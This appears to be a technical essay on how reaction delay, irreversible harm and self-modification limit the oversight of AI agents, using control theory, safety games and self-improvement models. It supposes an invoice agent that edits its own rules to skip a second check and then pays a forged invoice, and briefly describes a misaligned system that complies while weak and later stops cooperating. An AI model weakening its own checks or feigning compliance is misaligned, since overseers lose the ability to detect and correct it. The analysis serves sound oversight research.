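# Delay and irreversible harm in the oversight of self-changing agents

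## What delay, irreversibility and self-change mean here

Overseeing an AI agent means watching what it does and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. An agent here is a program that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools to do things such as send email, move money or change code. Oversight takes time because someone has to notice a fault, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and the agent usually keeps running in the meantime. This delay often does little harm. It becomes serious when no one can reverse what the agent did, and more so when the agent changes as it runs, because a correction designed for last week's agent is then applied to a different one. Researchers in control engineering, game theory, evolutionary modelling and AI safety have asked how long the delay can be, relative to the time harm takes to occur, before oversight fails.

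Suppose a company lets an agent that pays supplier invoices revise its own instruction file. At nine on Monday morning, the agent adds a rule that invoices from known suppliers need no second check. At nine on Tuesday, it pays a forged invoice under that rule, and by six that evening the money can no longer be recovered. On Thursday morning, an employee reads the week's change log, sees the rule and deletes it. This removes the rule but doesn't bring back the money. This can happen even if the agent isn't malicious and the employee isn't careless. The employee would have prevented the loss by reading the log and deleting the rule on Monday afternoon.

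The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this situation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), long before anyone could build such an agent. He considered machines that people cannot usefully interfere with once they are started, because their operation is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" in time. He advised people to be sure, before starting such a machine, that the purpose they gave it is the one they want.

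### Two clocks

The *overseer* is the person, institution or program that watches an agent and can correct or stop it. A *self-changing agent* is an agent, or a population of agents, whose behaviour changes during oversight through learning, selection or edits to itself.

The overseer's *reaction delay* has two parts. The *observation delay* runs from an event to the moment the overseer knows of it. The *action delay* runs from that moment until a correction takes effect, and it includes the time to decide. Wiener illustrated observation delay with the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output, who goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He illustrated action delay with the sorcerer's apprentice, who sees the water rising but would drown while searching his master's library for the spell that stops the broom. Wiener compared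 a lack of information to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he receives no sense of his body's position. Similarly, a better stop button does not shorten the observation delay.

The other clock, *harm time*, runs from the first detectable sign of a harmful process to the point at which no one can undo the harm. In the invoice case, harm time is 33 hours if the new rule itself counts as the first sign. The observation delay is 72 hours, and an action delay of one hour brings the reaction delay to 73. Even with no action delay, the reaction would have come too late to save the money. Reading the log every afternoon would have shortened the observation delay enough to save it.

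A correction can avert irreversible harm only if it takes effect before the harm occurs. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) call it a speed mismatch when the time to harm is shorter than the time the supervising system needs to react, or to understand and react if people are involved.

Harm time depends on the detector as well as on the harm. If the new rule looks innocent and only the forged payment gives the problem away, the clock starts on Tuesday morning and harm time shrinks to nine hours. A little algebra shows how this works for a deviation that grows in proportion to itself. Let the deviation be $x_0$ when it first becomes visible, let $L$ be the level past which no one can undo it, and let $a$ be the *drift rate*, the speed at which an uncorrected deviation grows as a fraction of itself per unit of time. Then $x(t) = x_0 e^{at}$, and harm time is

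$$H = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{L}{x_0}.$$

If a deviation doubles every day and becomes visible at one hundredth of the level at which it is irreversible, there are about 6.6 days between the two points. Doubling the detector's sensitivity adds one day, while halving the drift rate adds 6.6 days. These figures hold only if the drift rate is constant, which is a strong assumption about an agent that changes itself.

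### Harm that no correction can reach

Engineers respond to many software faults with a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that an agent's irreversible actions may leave no safe state to return to. They make a related criticism of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to give human overseers a "stop" button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state. They read the article as assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

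*Irreversible harm* is a state that no later correction can undo. Modellers represent it in three ways, and the choice determines how much warning the overseer gets.

The most literal form of irreversibility is the *absorbing state*. In a model where a system moves between states with given probabilities, an absorbing state is one that the system can enter but cannot leave. For example, a company account might be sound, exposed or emptied, where only "emptied" is absorbing. The overseer has to make an exposed account sound again before it is emptied, so the chance of saving it depends on how the rate of rescue compares with the rate of loss.

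A *threshold* suits harm that builds up. Some quantity grows, as in the equation above, and past a certain level correction no longer works. An overseer who can measure the quantity can, in principle, see it approaching that level.

A *sudden jump* is a harmful event with no visible warning, so harm time is close to zero. The event has a *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. At best, the overseer has the commit window, the time between when an agent starts an irreversible action and when that action becomes final.

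These representations overlap, since a jump or a crossed threshold can put the system in an absorbing state. But a modeller who assumes a gradual approach to a threshold gives the overseer a warning sign that assuming a jump would remove. Two models can therefore give different results about whether oversight is possible solely because they differ in this assumption.

Single actions can also be irreversible. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an agent works in a simulated back office, and an AI supervisor is queried before every action that no one can undo. The supervisor may let the action proceed or substitute another, but it can intervene only once in the whole run, and a needless intervention counts against it just as a missed mistake does. This is default-stop, because the action waits for the supervisor's answer; under default-continue, the agent would keep acting in the meantime. The design requires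 someone to mark the irreversible actions correctly beforehand, which is difficult for self-changing agents. In the invoice case, the Monday edit was a line of text that anyone could delete, so a filter for irreversible actions would have caught the payment but let the edit through.

### What "evolving" means

Some authors who write about evolving agents mean a population in which the mix of strategies changes. The standard tool is the replicator equation,

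$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $x_i$ is the share of the population that follows strategy $i$, $f_i$ is the payoff of that strategy and $\bar f$ is the average payoff. A strategy that pays better than average spreads. No individual has to learn anything. Delay enters when today's payoffs, punishments included, depend on what the population was doing some time ago. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts from a delayed equation of this type and goes on to agents that learn from experience on a network.

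The second meaning of self-change is learning, in which one agent changes its policy in response to results. Wiener could already cite working programs that played checkers. Such a program paused from time to time to review its record of past games and change the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that the makers of such programs no longer had fully effective control over them.

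The third meaning, edits to oneself, is the one in the invoice case. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, starts from a live agent called Aineko, which can edit the files that describe its own character, keeps several tiers of memory, runs continuously and acts on the internet. The formal version is short. If $x_t$ is the full state of the agent at step $t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = M(x_t, u_t, e_t, a_t), \qquad y_t = O(x_t).$$

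The next state depends on the present state, the task $u_t$, events in the environment $e_t$ and the agent's action $a_t$. The overseer sees only $y_t$, a partial view made up of logs, visible files and behaviour. Problems arise when the full state drifts significantly faster than the visible part.

Tallam divides the state into five layers: the original training, the later training that shapes the model's conduct, the agent's written self-description, its memory, and any changes to the model's weights while in use. Each layer gets a score for how hard it is to govern,

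$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o+\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ how strongly it affects the rest, $r$ how reversible it is, $o$ how observable it is, and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Reversibility here is a matter of degree, from 0 to 1, rather than a line that the system crosses. With illustrative values the self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. Tallam chose these values by judgement and did not measure them. The self-description changes most often of all, but anyone can read it and restore it.

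Tallam also calls slow review a risk factor in its own right. An edit to the self-description shapes what the agent stores in memory, so the longer the edit stays in place, the less deleting it later restores. Yet the score includes only how fast a layer changes and how easily someone could reverse the change, not how long the overseer takes.

Some systems restrict how an agent can change itself. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes software around an agent whose underlying model stays fixed while its written rules change. The agent can propose rules, but only those that pass a validation step become permanent, and the agent has no access to the evaluator, the test cases or the record of accepted changes. The design assumes that the agent does not try to get around it. It also cannot detect a rule that damages behaviour the test cases don't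 cover, so the overseer has to wait for signs of that damage when the agent is in use.

### Three ways oversight fails

A correction may come too late, as it does in the invoice case and for Wiener's driver, whose car hits the wall before he can react to what he sees. Preventing this requires shortening the reaction delay, lengthening the harm time or ruling out the harmful action in advance.

A late correction may also make matters worse while everything is still reversible. Suppose the employee responds to Thursday's log by requiring a second check on every invoice. During the week, the agent has independently become overcautious and begun to flag most invoices itself, so payments stall. The employee sees the backlog in the next log and lifts the check, just as the agent is growing lax again. Each correction would have suited the agent a week earlier, but now pushes it further in the direction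 it is already moving, and the swings can grow. The *critical delay* of a model is the delay above which its overseer can no longer keep the system stable. It depends on how strongly the overseer corrects and how fast the agent drifts, and is not determined by harm time. Stronger corrections can lower it.

An agent may also outgrow its overseer. The delays are acceptable at the start, but the agent gets faster or its work gets harder to understand, and the people and tools that watch it do not keep pace. Wiener thought that people's understanding of their machines needed to advance in step with the machines' performance to prevent disaster. Regulators face a slow version of this problem. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the AI Act relies largely on reports made before a system reaches the market, which may be accurate when filed but miss what an adapting agent later does. A fixed target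 for the reaction delay does not protect against this failure, because a delay that was safe last year may not be safe now.

### Oversight, control and an early checklist

Manheim and Homewood distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms that much of the literature uses interchangeably. Control is operational and happens before or while a system runs to prevent failures, as when a sandbox blocks payments above a limit. Oversight either comes after the event, as in an audit of last month's payments, or is a matter of policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives. Fuel injection in a car is too fast for any human to supervise as it happens, so engineers build the limits in beforehand. Banks can tolerate some fraud that they catch late because they can often still reverse the transaction. Manheim and Homewood list slow detection and irreversibility among the ways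 after-the-fact review fails.

The line between oversight and control is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control when something looks wrong, and they acknowledge that the same quality check on a production line can count as either. For questions of delay, it is more useful to distinguish interventions by when they happen. *Runtime oversight* is monitoring and intervention while the agent runs, whatever the organisation calls it. *Prevention* removes the harmful action from what the agent can do before it runs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives the usual argument for runtime oversight: agents can make serious or irreversible errors, reviewers who see only the outputs do not reliably catch them, and no one can list and test every possible sequence of actions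 in advance. The last point also limits prevention, which can only remove actions that someone thought of.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) is an early attempt to include time in a risk assessment. It uses four "timely intervention indicators": time delay, observability, human attention and correctability. Time delay is how long an AI system's output takes to have a significant effect, so a long delay is good. It is closer to harm time than to the overseer's lag. Assessors give it as an order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours), score observability and correctability from 0 to 5, and record how often a person looks at the system.

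Williams and Yampolskiy applied the list to a robot vacuum cleaner and to HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both act within seconds or less and get human attention only at intervals of weeks, so judged on timing alone, neither could be overseen. They differ in correctability, which is 5 for the vacuum cleaner and 0 for HAL, and in the damage each could do. Williams and Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is to add an oversight component or a monitoring protocol where the time delay is very small and observability or attention is poor, unless the effects are trivial. The list does not compare the system's delay with the overseer's, and they do not specify the point at which intervention stops working.

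The models used to look for such a point differ in where the delay occurs and in what, if anything, is irreversible.

| Family | Where delay enters | Where irreversibility enters |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback theory | The correction responds to an earlier state of the system | Often absent; a deviation that grows without limit stands in for it |
| Worst-case games | The overseer chooses moves on old information | A set of states that the system must never enter |
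| Probability models | Time passes between an event and the response | An absorbing state, or a jump with a hazard rate |
| Simulated populations | Punishment follows earlier behaviour | Often absent; the population can swing back |
| Growth models | The overseer's abilities lag behind the agents' | A gap too wide to close |
| Experiments on language-model agents | Edits and memories pile up before review | Changed behaviour that survives a rollback |
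| Recorded incidents | Time passes between onset, discovery and containment | Losses that nobody could recover |

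## How much delay a feedback correction can bear

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system on course by measuring it and acting on the measurements. Its simplest models use one number for the deviation and another for the delay. In these models, an overseer can tolerate much more delay when stopping a process once than when holding it steady while it runs.

### Stopping once

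Take again a deviation that grows at drift rate $a$ from its first visible size $x_0$ and becomes irreversible at the level $L$. A single stop works only if the overseer's reaction delay $T$ is shorter than the harm time:

$$T < \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{L}{x_0}.$$

Suppose $L$ is eight times $x_0$ and the deviation doubles every five days. It reaches $L$ after three doublings, so the limit on delay is 15 days. An overseer who needs 14 days stops the process when the deviation is about 7 times its first visible size, just in time. Now suppose the agent changes itself so that the deviation doubles every four days. The limit falls to 12 days, and the same overseer stops the process when the deviation is about 11 times its first visible size, which is too late.

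In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, the control engineer Francesco Casella (2020) fitted a simple model to the first wave in China, Italy, France and the UK, and found a real case of this. In the strategy he calls suppression, a government waits until reported cases reach an alarming number and then imposes a lockdown strict enough to make infections fall. This worked despite long delays, but active cases kept rising after the decision, to 8 times their trigger value in Italy and 10 times in France. Growth during Italy's nine-day reporting delay accounts for a factor of only about 3.3. The rest came from slow recovery, because patients stayed ill for about a month and new cases kept adding to old ones. A government with a fixed number of intensive-care beds therefore has to set its trigger at an eighth or a tenth of the number of cases that would fill them. The formula above leaves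 out this after-effect, so its limit is optimistic wherever harm keeps building after the stop.

### Holding a process level

A company usually wants its agent to keep working, so the overseer has to correct it again and again. The standard model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-T),$$

where $k$, the *gain*, is how strongly the overseer corrects. A gain of 0.2 per day means that the overseer pushes the deviation down each day by 20% of what the latest reading shows. The reading is out of date by the time the correction lands. Only the total delay matters here, so a day spent noticing costs as much as a day spent deciding.

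If $k$ is smaller than $a$, the correction is too weak to match the drift even with no delay. If $k$ is larger, a long enough delay makes the deviation swing back and forth, because corrections keep arriving after the need for them has passed. At the edge of stability the swings neither grow nor shrink, so $x(t) = \cos\omega t$ for some frequency $\omega$. Putting this into the equation and matching the sine and cosine terms gives $a = k\cos\omega T$ and $\omega = k\sin\omega T$. Solving for $T$ gives the critical delay,

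$$T_c = \frac{\arccos(a/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-a^2}}.$$

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, derive the same expression for the critical delay from a textbook theorem. The deviation dies away below this delay and grows above it. They also prove that the critical delay falls steadily as the gain $k$ rises. It is close to $1/a$ when $k$ is barely larger than $a$, and it shrinks towards zero for very strong corrections. So a stabilising gain exists only if $aT < 1$.

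We can derive this limit roughly by assuming that the deviation changes slowly, so that the old reading $x(t-T)$ is approximately $x(t) - T\,dx/dt$. Substituting this into the model gives $(1-kT)\,dx/dt = (a-k)\,x$. The deviation shrinks if $k$ is above $a$ and $kT$ is below 1. A value of $k$ can meet both conditions only if $aT$ is below 1.

With a five-day doubling time, $1/a$ is 7.2 days, so the 14-day overseer, who could stop the process once, cannot hold it level by reacting to the latest reading, whatever gain they choose.

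With a delay of $T = 5$ days, an overseer can keep the deviation from growing only if the gain $k$ is between $a$ and about $1.67a$, or 0.139 to 0.232 per day. At $k = 2a$, the deviation swings with a period of about 29 days, and the swings roughly double in size each period. An overseer who takes these swings as a sign of weak oversight and corrects harder makes them worse.

Self-change narrows this range from both ends. If the doubling time drops to four days while the delay stays at five, only gains between 0.173 and 0.213 per day are stable. Gains of 0.15 and 0.22 both worked before, but now the first is too weak and the second too strong.

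Delayed correction can destabilize even an agent that does not drift. With $a = 0$, the stability condition becomes $kT < \pi/2$, or about 1.57. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives this threshold for a gain of one, and measuring time in units of $1/k$ extends it to any gain. The factor $\pi/2$ also appears in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022), which compares the delay with the average time a person stays infectious.

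An overseer should stay well inside this limit if random disturbances keep acting on the agent. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) shows that, without drift, the variance of the deviation has a single minimum as the gain changes. The minimum lies at $kT \approx 0.74$, less than half the stability limit. Raising the gain past that point increases the variance, even while the loop remains stable.

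In Casella's second strategy, mitigation, a government tightens and loosens its measures to hold infections steady at a rate hospitals can manage. Before full lockdown, the doubling times in the four countries were 4.3 to 5.8 days and the delays were 9 to 12 days. This puts $aT$ at about 1.2 for Italy and the UK, 1.6 for France and 1.9 for China, so all four fail the simple condition. Casella required a safety margin beyond bare stability because nobody knew exactly how much a given measure would reduce infections. With a conventional margin, his condition is $aT < 0.156$, which means the delay has to be less than about a quarter of the doubling time. He concluded that mitigation was likely to be difficult or impossible unless each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others, and that halving the delay would raise this limit only to 1.2. His analysis covers carefully tuned linear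 controllers, and he says no theorem extends it to every possible policy.

### Acting on a forecast

The 14-day overseer fails at this task because they correct the agent as it was two weeks ago. They could instead estimate where the deviation will be when the correction lands, and correct that. Let $u(t)$ be the correction issued at time $t$, which takes effect at $t+T$. The forecast is

$$\hat{x}(t+T) = e^{aT}x(t) + \int_t^{t+T} e^{a(t+T-r)}\,u(r-T)\,dr.$$

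The first term is what the present deviation would grow into without correction. The second adds the effect of corrections the overseer has issued that have not yet arrived. If the forecast is exact and the overseer sets $u(t) = -k\,\hat{x}(t+T)$, each correction is proportional to the deviation present when it arrives. The delay then drops out of the equation, and any gain above $a$ works at any $T$.

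Engineers have used this idea for decades. According to *Intermittent Control in Man and Machine* (2014), the Smith predictor of 1959, an early version, does not work on systems that are unstable when left alone, but a later design based on the system's full state does. For cases where the controller cannot measure the full state, Kunisch and Rodrigues combine such a predictor with an estimator that reconstructs the state from a few sensors.

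Forecasting doesn't remove the limit on a one-off stop. The first correction still takes $T$ to arrive, and by then the deviation has grown to $x_0e^{aT}$. If that is past $L$, no later correction helps. With our 14-day overseer, the deviation stays within $L$ until the first correction arrives if it doubles every five days, but not if it doubles every four.

The forecast also depends on knowing the delay. According to *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019), most published designs assume the delay is known perfectly, but reviews in an organisation rarely take the same time twice. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, discuss controllers that follow one fixed linear rule and have to work at every delay from zero up to some maximum. For a process with a single growing mode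 like this one, that maximum cannot exceed $2/a$. This is twice the delay that simple proportional correction can tolerate, but the exact forecast had no such limit.

| How the overseer corrects | Limit on the reaction delay | Doubling in 5 days | Doubling in 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stop, with $L = 8x_0$ | $(\ln 8)/a$ | 15 days | 12 days |
| In proportion to the latest reading | $1/a$ | 7.2 days | 5.8 days |
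| The same task with Casella's safety margin | $0.156/a$ | 1.1 days | 0.9 days |
| Any fixed linear rule, delay not known in advance | $2/a$ | 14.4 days | 11.5 days |
| Exact forecast, no noise, no irreversible level | none | none | none |

### What noise costs

No overseer can forecast random events that haven't happened yet. Suppose small independent shocks of intensity $s$ hit the agent all the time. A shock that arrives just after the overseer's last reading grows for the whole delay before any correction can answer it, while a later shock grows for less time. Adding up their contributions gives the variance of the forecast error,

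$$\int_0^T s^2e^{2a(T-r)}\,dr = \frac{s^2\left(e^{2aT}-1\right)}{2a}.$$

*Performance Bounds for Sampling and Remote Estimation of Gauss-Markov Processes* (Ornee and Sun, 2021) obtains the same expression for an estimator that receives its samples late. With a five-day doubling time, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is $3.3s$ at a delay of 5 days, $13s$ at 14 days and $92s$ at 28 days. These figures are for a forecaster with a perfect model, so better forecasting cannot reduce them.

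Ornee and Sun let the delay vary at random, which matters a great deal for a growing process. One overseer might always take 14 days, while another answers at once half the time and takes 28 days otherwise. Both average 14 days, but the second has about 25 times the error variance. An organisation's reported average response time can therefore hide most of its exposure.

Errors in the readings also grow. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that, in the worst case, a loop of this kind amplifies measurement noise by a factor of at least $e^{aT}$, whatever the controller does. Its example is a person balancing a stick on an open palm with a visual delay of about 0.3 seconds. A shorter stick falls faster, so it has a higher drift rate. The factor is about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre and about 6.7 for one of 25 centimetres.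 For the overseer with a 14-day delay and a process that doubles every five days, the factor is 7, roughly the same as for the shorter stick.

Leong and Doyle also found that it matters where the person looks. A long stick watched at a low point is harder to balance than a shorter stick watched at the top. An overseer who sees only an agent's logs and visible files probably faces a similar difficulty, though nobody has worked out how much harder this makes it to correct a language-model agent.

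Irreversible harm can still occur when the deviation is stable. In the model with noise, a stable deviation keeps fluctuating and, given enough time, will exceed any fixed level, including $L$. A good controller makes crossing $L$ rare but cannot rule it out.

### Why self-change spoils the forecast

The forecast multiplies today's reading by $e^{aT}$, so an error in the drift rate compounds over the whole delay. Suppose the overseer still believes that the deviation doubles every five days when it now doubles every four. If left uncorrected, the deviation will be 19% larger than the overseer expects after 5 days and 62% larger after 14 days.

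It's tempting to think that the overseer can make up for this with a higher gain. Often they can't, and the reason lies in the second term of the forecast, the corrections that are still on their way. Let $a'$ be the true drift rate and suppose the corrections are just strong enough to hold the deviation at some constant size $x$, so that $u = -a'x$. The overseer's forecast is then

$$\hat{x} = x\left[\frac{a'}{a} - \frac{a'-a}{a}\,e^{aT}\right].$$

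With an old doubling time of five days, a new one of four and a delay of 14 days, the bracket equals $1.25 - 0.25\times 6.96$, or about $-0.49$. The deviation is at $x$, but the overseer's model predicts that corrections already issued will push it well below zero. So the overseer eases off or pushes the other way, and the deviation grows. A higher gain only makes the overseer act more strongly on the wrong forecast. In this example no gain works once the delay exceeds 11.6 days. At a delay of 5 days the bracket is 0.75, so a gain that works is still possible.

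In general, forecasting fails at every gain if the drift rate has risen and $(a'-a)/a'$ is larger than $e^{-aT}$, so the tolerable error in the model shrinks exponentially with the delay. *Robust Predictor Feedback for Discrete-Time Systems with Input Delays* (2012) reports that tolerance also fell rapidly with delay in a different system with an uncertain parameter. It attributes this to the difficulty of the control problem rather than to the predictor. That seems right, because an overseer who doesn't forecast would already have failed at these delays.

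The overseer can try to re-estimate the drift rate from recent data. But even the newest data are late, and telling a real change from noise takes several readings, which adds a detection delay to $T$. Re-estimation can work if the drift rate rises gradually over months. It works much less well for an agent that edits its own instruction file, since a single edit can change the drift rate between readings.

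### Steering a system that improves itself

Some alignment researchers have proposed using feedback control on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then does the same. Much earlier writing assumed that developers would have to give the first system exactly the right values, because small errors would compound over the generations. Proponents of feedback compare this to launching a rocket at Mars and never adjusting its course. Real spacecraft reach their destinations because people measure and correct their course on the way. Developers could likewise start with a reasonably well-behaved model, test it after every round of improvement and retrain it whenever it drifts.

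Feedback correction would need sensors, such as behavioural tests and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and actuators, such as further training or direct changes to the model's internal activity. It would also need a target and a way to measure the distance from it. Proponents recognise that long delays can make a controllable system uncontrollable. They suggest watching the trend in the distance from the target as well as its current level, and pausing the system after each round until the tests are finished.

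The formulas support the central idea when $aT$ is small. The rocket comparison makes this condition easy to miss, because a signal takes minutes to reach a spacecraft whose flight lasts months, so the error barely grows before a correction arrives. When $aT$ is this small, feedback can tolerate a poor start and a crude model, as claimed. At $aT = 2$, a crude model is no longer good enough.

Pausing is the strongest part of the proposal. If the agent stands still during the review, the deviation grows only while the agent runs. Let each run last a time $h$, and let each review remove a fraction $c$ of the deviation. The deviation shrinks from one round to the next if

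$$1 - e^{-ah} < c < 1 + e^{-ah}.$$

With five-day runs and a five-day doubling time, each review has to correct by more than 0.5 and less than 1.5 times the deviation. The deviation must also stay below $L$ during each run. The review can take a day or a year, provided that the pause also stops the effects of the agent's earlier actions. A payment sent before the pause, for example, continues to settle during it.

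How well periodic review protects against a deviation depends on how much the deviation grows within each round. If it can grow tenfold in a single round, a slow schedule gives little protection between reviews. Proponents also argue that people can easily stay in the loop if each round takes weeks or months, but the length of a round alone isn't enough to show this.

Other researchers have made the more basic objection that nobody has an agreed target for an AI system's values or a reliable measure of the distance from it, so the controller would have nothing sound to act on. A sharper version holds that if such a measure existed, developers could adjust the model until it scored well and would not need control theory. This second claim is right for a paused model, but it underrates delay in a running one, where the gain must not exceed the critical value even if the measure is perfect and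 developers have complete power over the model. The first objection stands, because every formula above assumes that someone can read $x$.

Another objection is that self-improvement may proceed in jumps, with small edits causing large changes in behaviour once a capability passes some threshold. The equations describe smooth growth, so they would not apply if this is true. A system may also be misaligned from the start but comply while it is too weak to gain from resisting. Its measured deviation would then stay near zero until it stopped cooperating. No feedback law can correct a deviation that measurements don't detect, so this case belongs with harms that come without warning.

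### Delays on the agent's side

The delays discussed so far are the overseer's, but the writer Mark Pesce argues in *Delayed Neutrons* (2026) that delay in the process being overseen is what keeps fast processes governable. His starting example is the nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that split further atoms, and each generation takes well under a thousandth of a second. No operator or control rod could keep up with growth at that pace. But a small fraction of the neutrons, well under one per cent, emerges only seconds later. Operators keep the immediate neutrons just short of sustaining the reaction by themselves, so the reaction depends on the late ones and changes over seconds. If the immediate neutrons become sufficient alone, the reactor is "prompt critical" and mechanical control is lost, which on the standard account is what happened at Chernobyl.

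Pesce sees similar delays in AI development. Training a new model takes months, building a chip factory takes three to four years, and some organisations require a person's signature before a system may loosen its own tests. He thinks oversight can work as long as these delays keep the cycle slower than the institutions that respond to it. He also thinks the delays are eroding, because researchers are building systems that improve while in use and a competitor who drops the signature requirement moves faster.

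*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a ratio $R$, roughly the amount of further improvement that one unit of AI-driven improvement produces. If $R$ is above 1, small gains amplify themselves, however long each cycle takes. As research throughput rises, the growth rate approaches $(\ln R)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the cycle time. With $R = 2$ and a 90-day cycle, capability doubles about every 90 days. If deviations grow at the same rate, which is an extra assumption, an overseer can keep them from growing with any delay below about 130 days. With a 5-day cycle, the limit is again 7.2 days. Pesce is right in this respect that a slower agent gives the overseer more time, and the allowable delay increases in direct proportion to the cycle time.

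The reactor comparison also contains a warning that concerns the fast path specifically. Suppose improvement travels along two routes, quick edits that an agent makes to its own tools and memory, and slow retraining. Let $R_f$ and $R_s$ be the further improvement that one unit brings about by each route, after delays $\tau_f$ and $\tau_s$. The growth rate $\lambda$ then satisfies

$$R_f\,e^{-\lambda\tau_f} + R_s\,e^{-\lambda\tau_s} = 1.$$

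Suppose edits have a delay of one day, retraining has a delay of 90 days, and $R_s = 0.2$. If $R_f$ is 0.9, edits alone die out, and the whole process doubles about every 99 days. If $R_f$ is 1.1, edits sustain themselves, and the doubling time falls to about 7 days. Under the same assumption about deviations, the 14-day overseer could easily hold the first process level but not the second, though a one-off stop at eight times the visible size would still come in time.

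Long training runs therefore protect the overseer only while the faster route cannot sustain growth by itself. Pesce wants insurers to ask how many months separate an AI system's generations and how many signatures its next version requires. These are sensible questions, but an insurer would also need an estimate of $R_f$, and a change from 0.9 to 1.1 might be hard to predict.

The effect of a two-week human review depends on whether the agent waits for the signature. If the agent waits (a default-stop gate), the review lengthens $\tau$ and slows the cycle. If the agent carries on and the reviewer can only object afterwards (a default-continue gate), the review lengthens $T$ and weakens the overseer. Pesce's gates are all default-stop, and his argument would reverse for a default-continue gate.

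Pesce chooses the insurance industry as overseer because an insurer can change a premium much faster than a parliament can change a law. Faster repricing shortens the action delay but not the observation delay. Pesce himself says that an insurer has to check an agent's records against real losses, which may take months to appear. A premium that changes within minutes but is based on old losses combines a high gain with a long delay, which produces growing swings in the linear model.

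## Guaranteeing safety with old information

Because feedback control cannot rule out irreversible harm, an overseer may want a guarantee that no sequence of moves by the agent can cause it. Computer scientists study such guarantees with *safety games*, in which the overseer plays against an opponent who is assumed to want the harm. The basic version does not use probabilities, so the overseer either has a strategy that prevents the harm against every opponent or has no such strategy.

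### Safety games

A modeller sets up a safety game by listing the system's possible states and marking some of them unsafe. The two players take turns. The overseer loses for good as soon as the system enters an unsafe state.

The opponent is whatever the overseer doesn't control. If the overseer can only let an agent run or hold it still, the agent's choices are the opponent's moves. If the overseer can check and replace each of the agent's actions, the opponent is the rest of the world, such as other drivers on a road.

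When there is no delay, the overseer can find the safe moves by working backwards. It crosses out the unsafe states, then every state from which the opponent can force the system into a crossed-out one, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to cross out. The remaining states form the *winning region*, and the overseer permits exactly those moves that stay inside it. A car moving too fast to stop before a wall is already outside the region, although it hasn't hit anything yet. According to Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions.

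### Deciding on old observations

Cano Córdoba defines delay by what the overseer's choice may depend on. An overseer works with observations delayed by $D$ steps if its response $\pi$ ignores the last $D$ observations:

$$\pi(h,\,o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{D-1},o_D)=\pi(h,\,o'_1,a_1,\dots,a_{D-1},o'_D).$$

Here $h$ is the earlier history, the $a$'s are actions, and the $o$'s and $o'$'s are any two sets of recent observations. The actions are the same on both sides because the overseer still remembers them. Old observations are usually consistent with several present states, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe in all of them.

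Suppose an agent moves along a row of cells, up to $s$ cells per step in either direction, and reaching the edge is final. The overseer last saw it 10 cells from the edge, $D$ steps ago. Under default-continue, the agent has kept moving since then and may be $sD$ cells closer. Another move is safe only if

$$10 > s(D+1).$$

The overseer can tolerate a delay of 8 steps at $s=1$, but only 3 at $s=2$. This limit corresponds to the one on a one-off stop, with steady movement in place of exponential growth. An agent that speeds itself up shortens the tolerable delay, and the overseer may not know that the agent has sped up. If the delay is 8 steps and the overseer believes $s$ is still 1, it would permit a move that could take an agent with $s=2$ up to 18 cells from where it was last seen.

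Distance is a good guide here because holding the agent still is the right remedy wherever it is. In other games, the remedy depends on something the overseer hasn't seen yet. Suppose the opponent chooses between two branches, and the safe move at the end of one is fatal at the end of the other. If news of the choice arrives too late, the overseer has to guess. Cano Córdoba proves that for any delay, there are games in which the overseer cannot guarantee safety even from a state arbitrarily many moves from harm. Conversely, if the opponent never has more than one possible move, the overseer can work out the present state from old observations and tolerate any delay, even close to harm. The exact forecast in feedback theory removed the effect of delay in a similar way.

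### Slow reports and slow orders

So far the overseer has faced only an observation delay, but its orders can also take effect late. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, study both delays in models where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. They show how to convert a model with constant or random delays into one without delay that differs only in the size of its state space.

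Slow reports and slow orders are interchangeable when the delay is constant. If reports are slow, the overseer acts now on a state from $D$ steps ago, and if orders are slow, it acts on the current state but the order lands $D$ steps later. In both cases, the action that takes effect is based on a state that is $D$ steps old and a list of the orders issued since. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025), which studies games with clocks, therefore replaces delayed perception with delayed action "without loss of generality".

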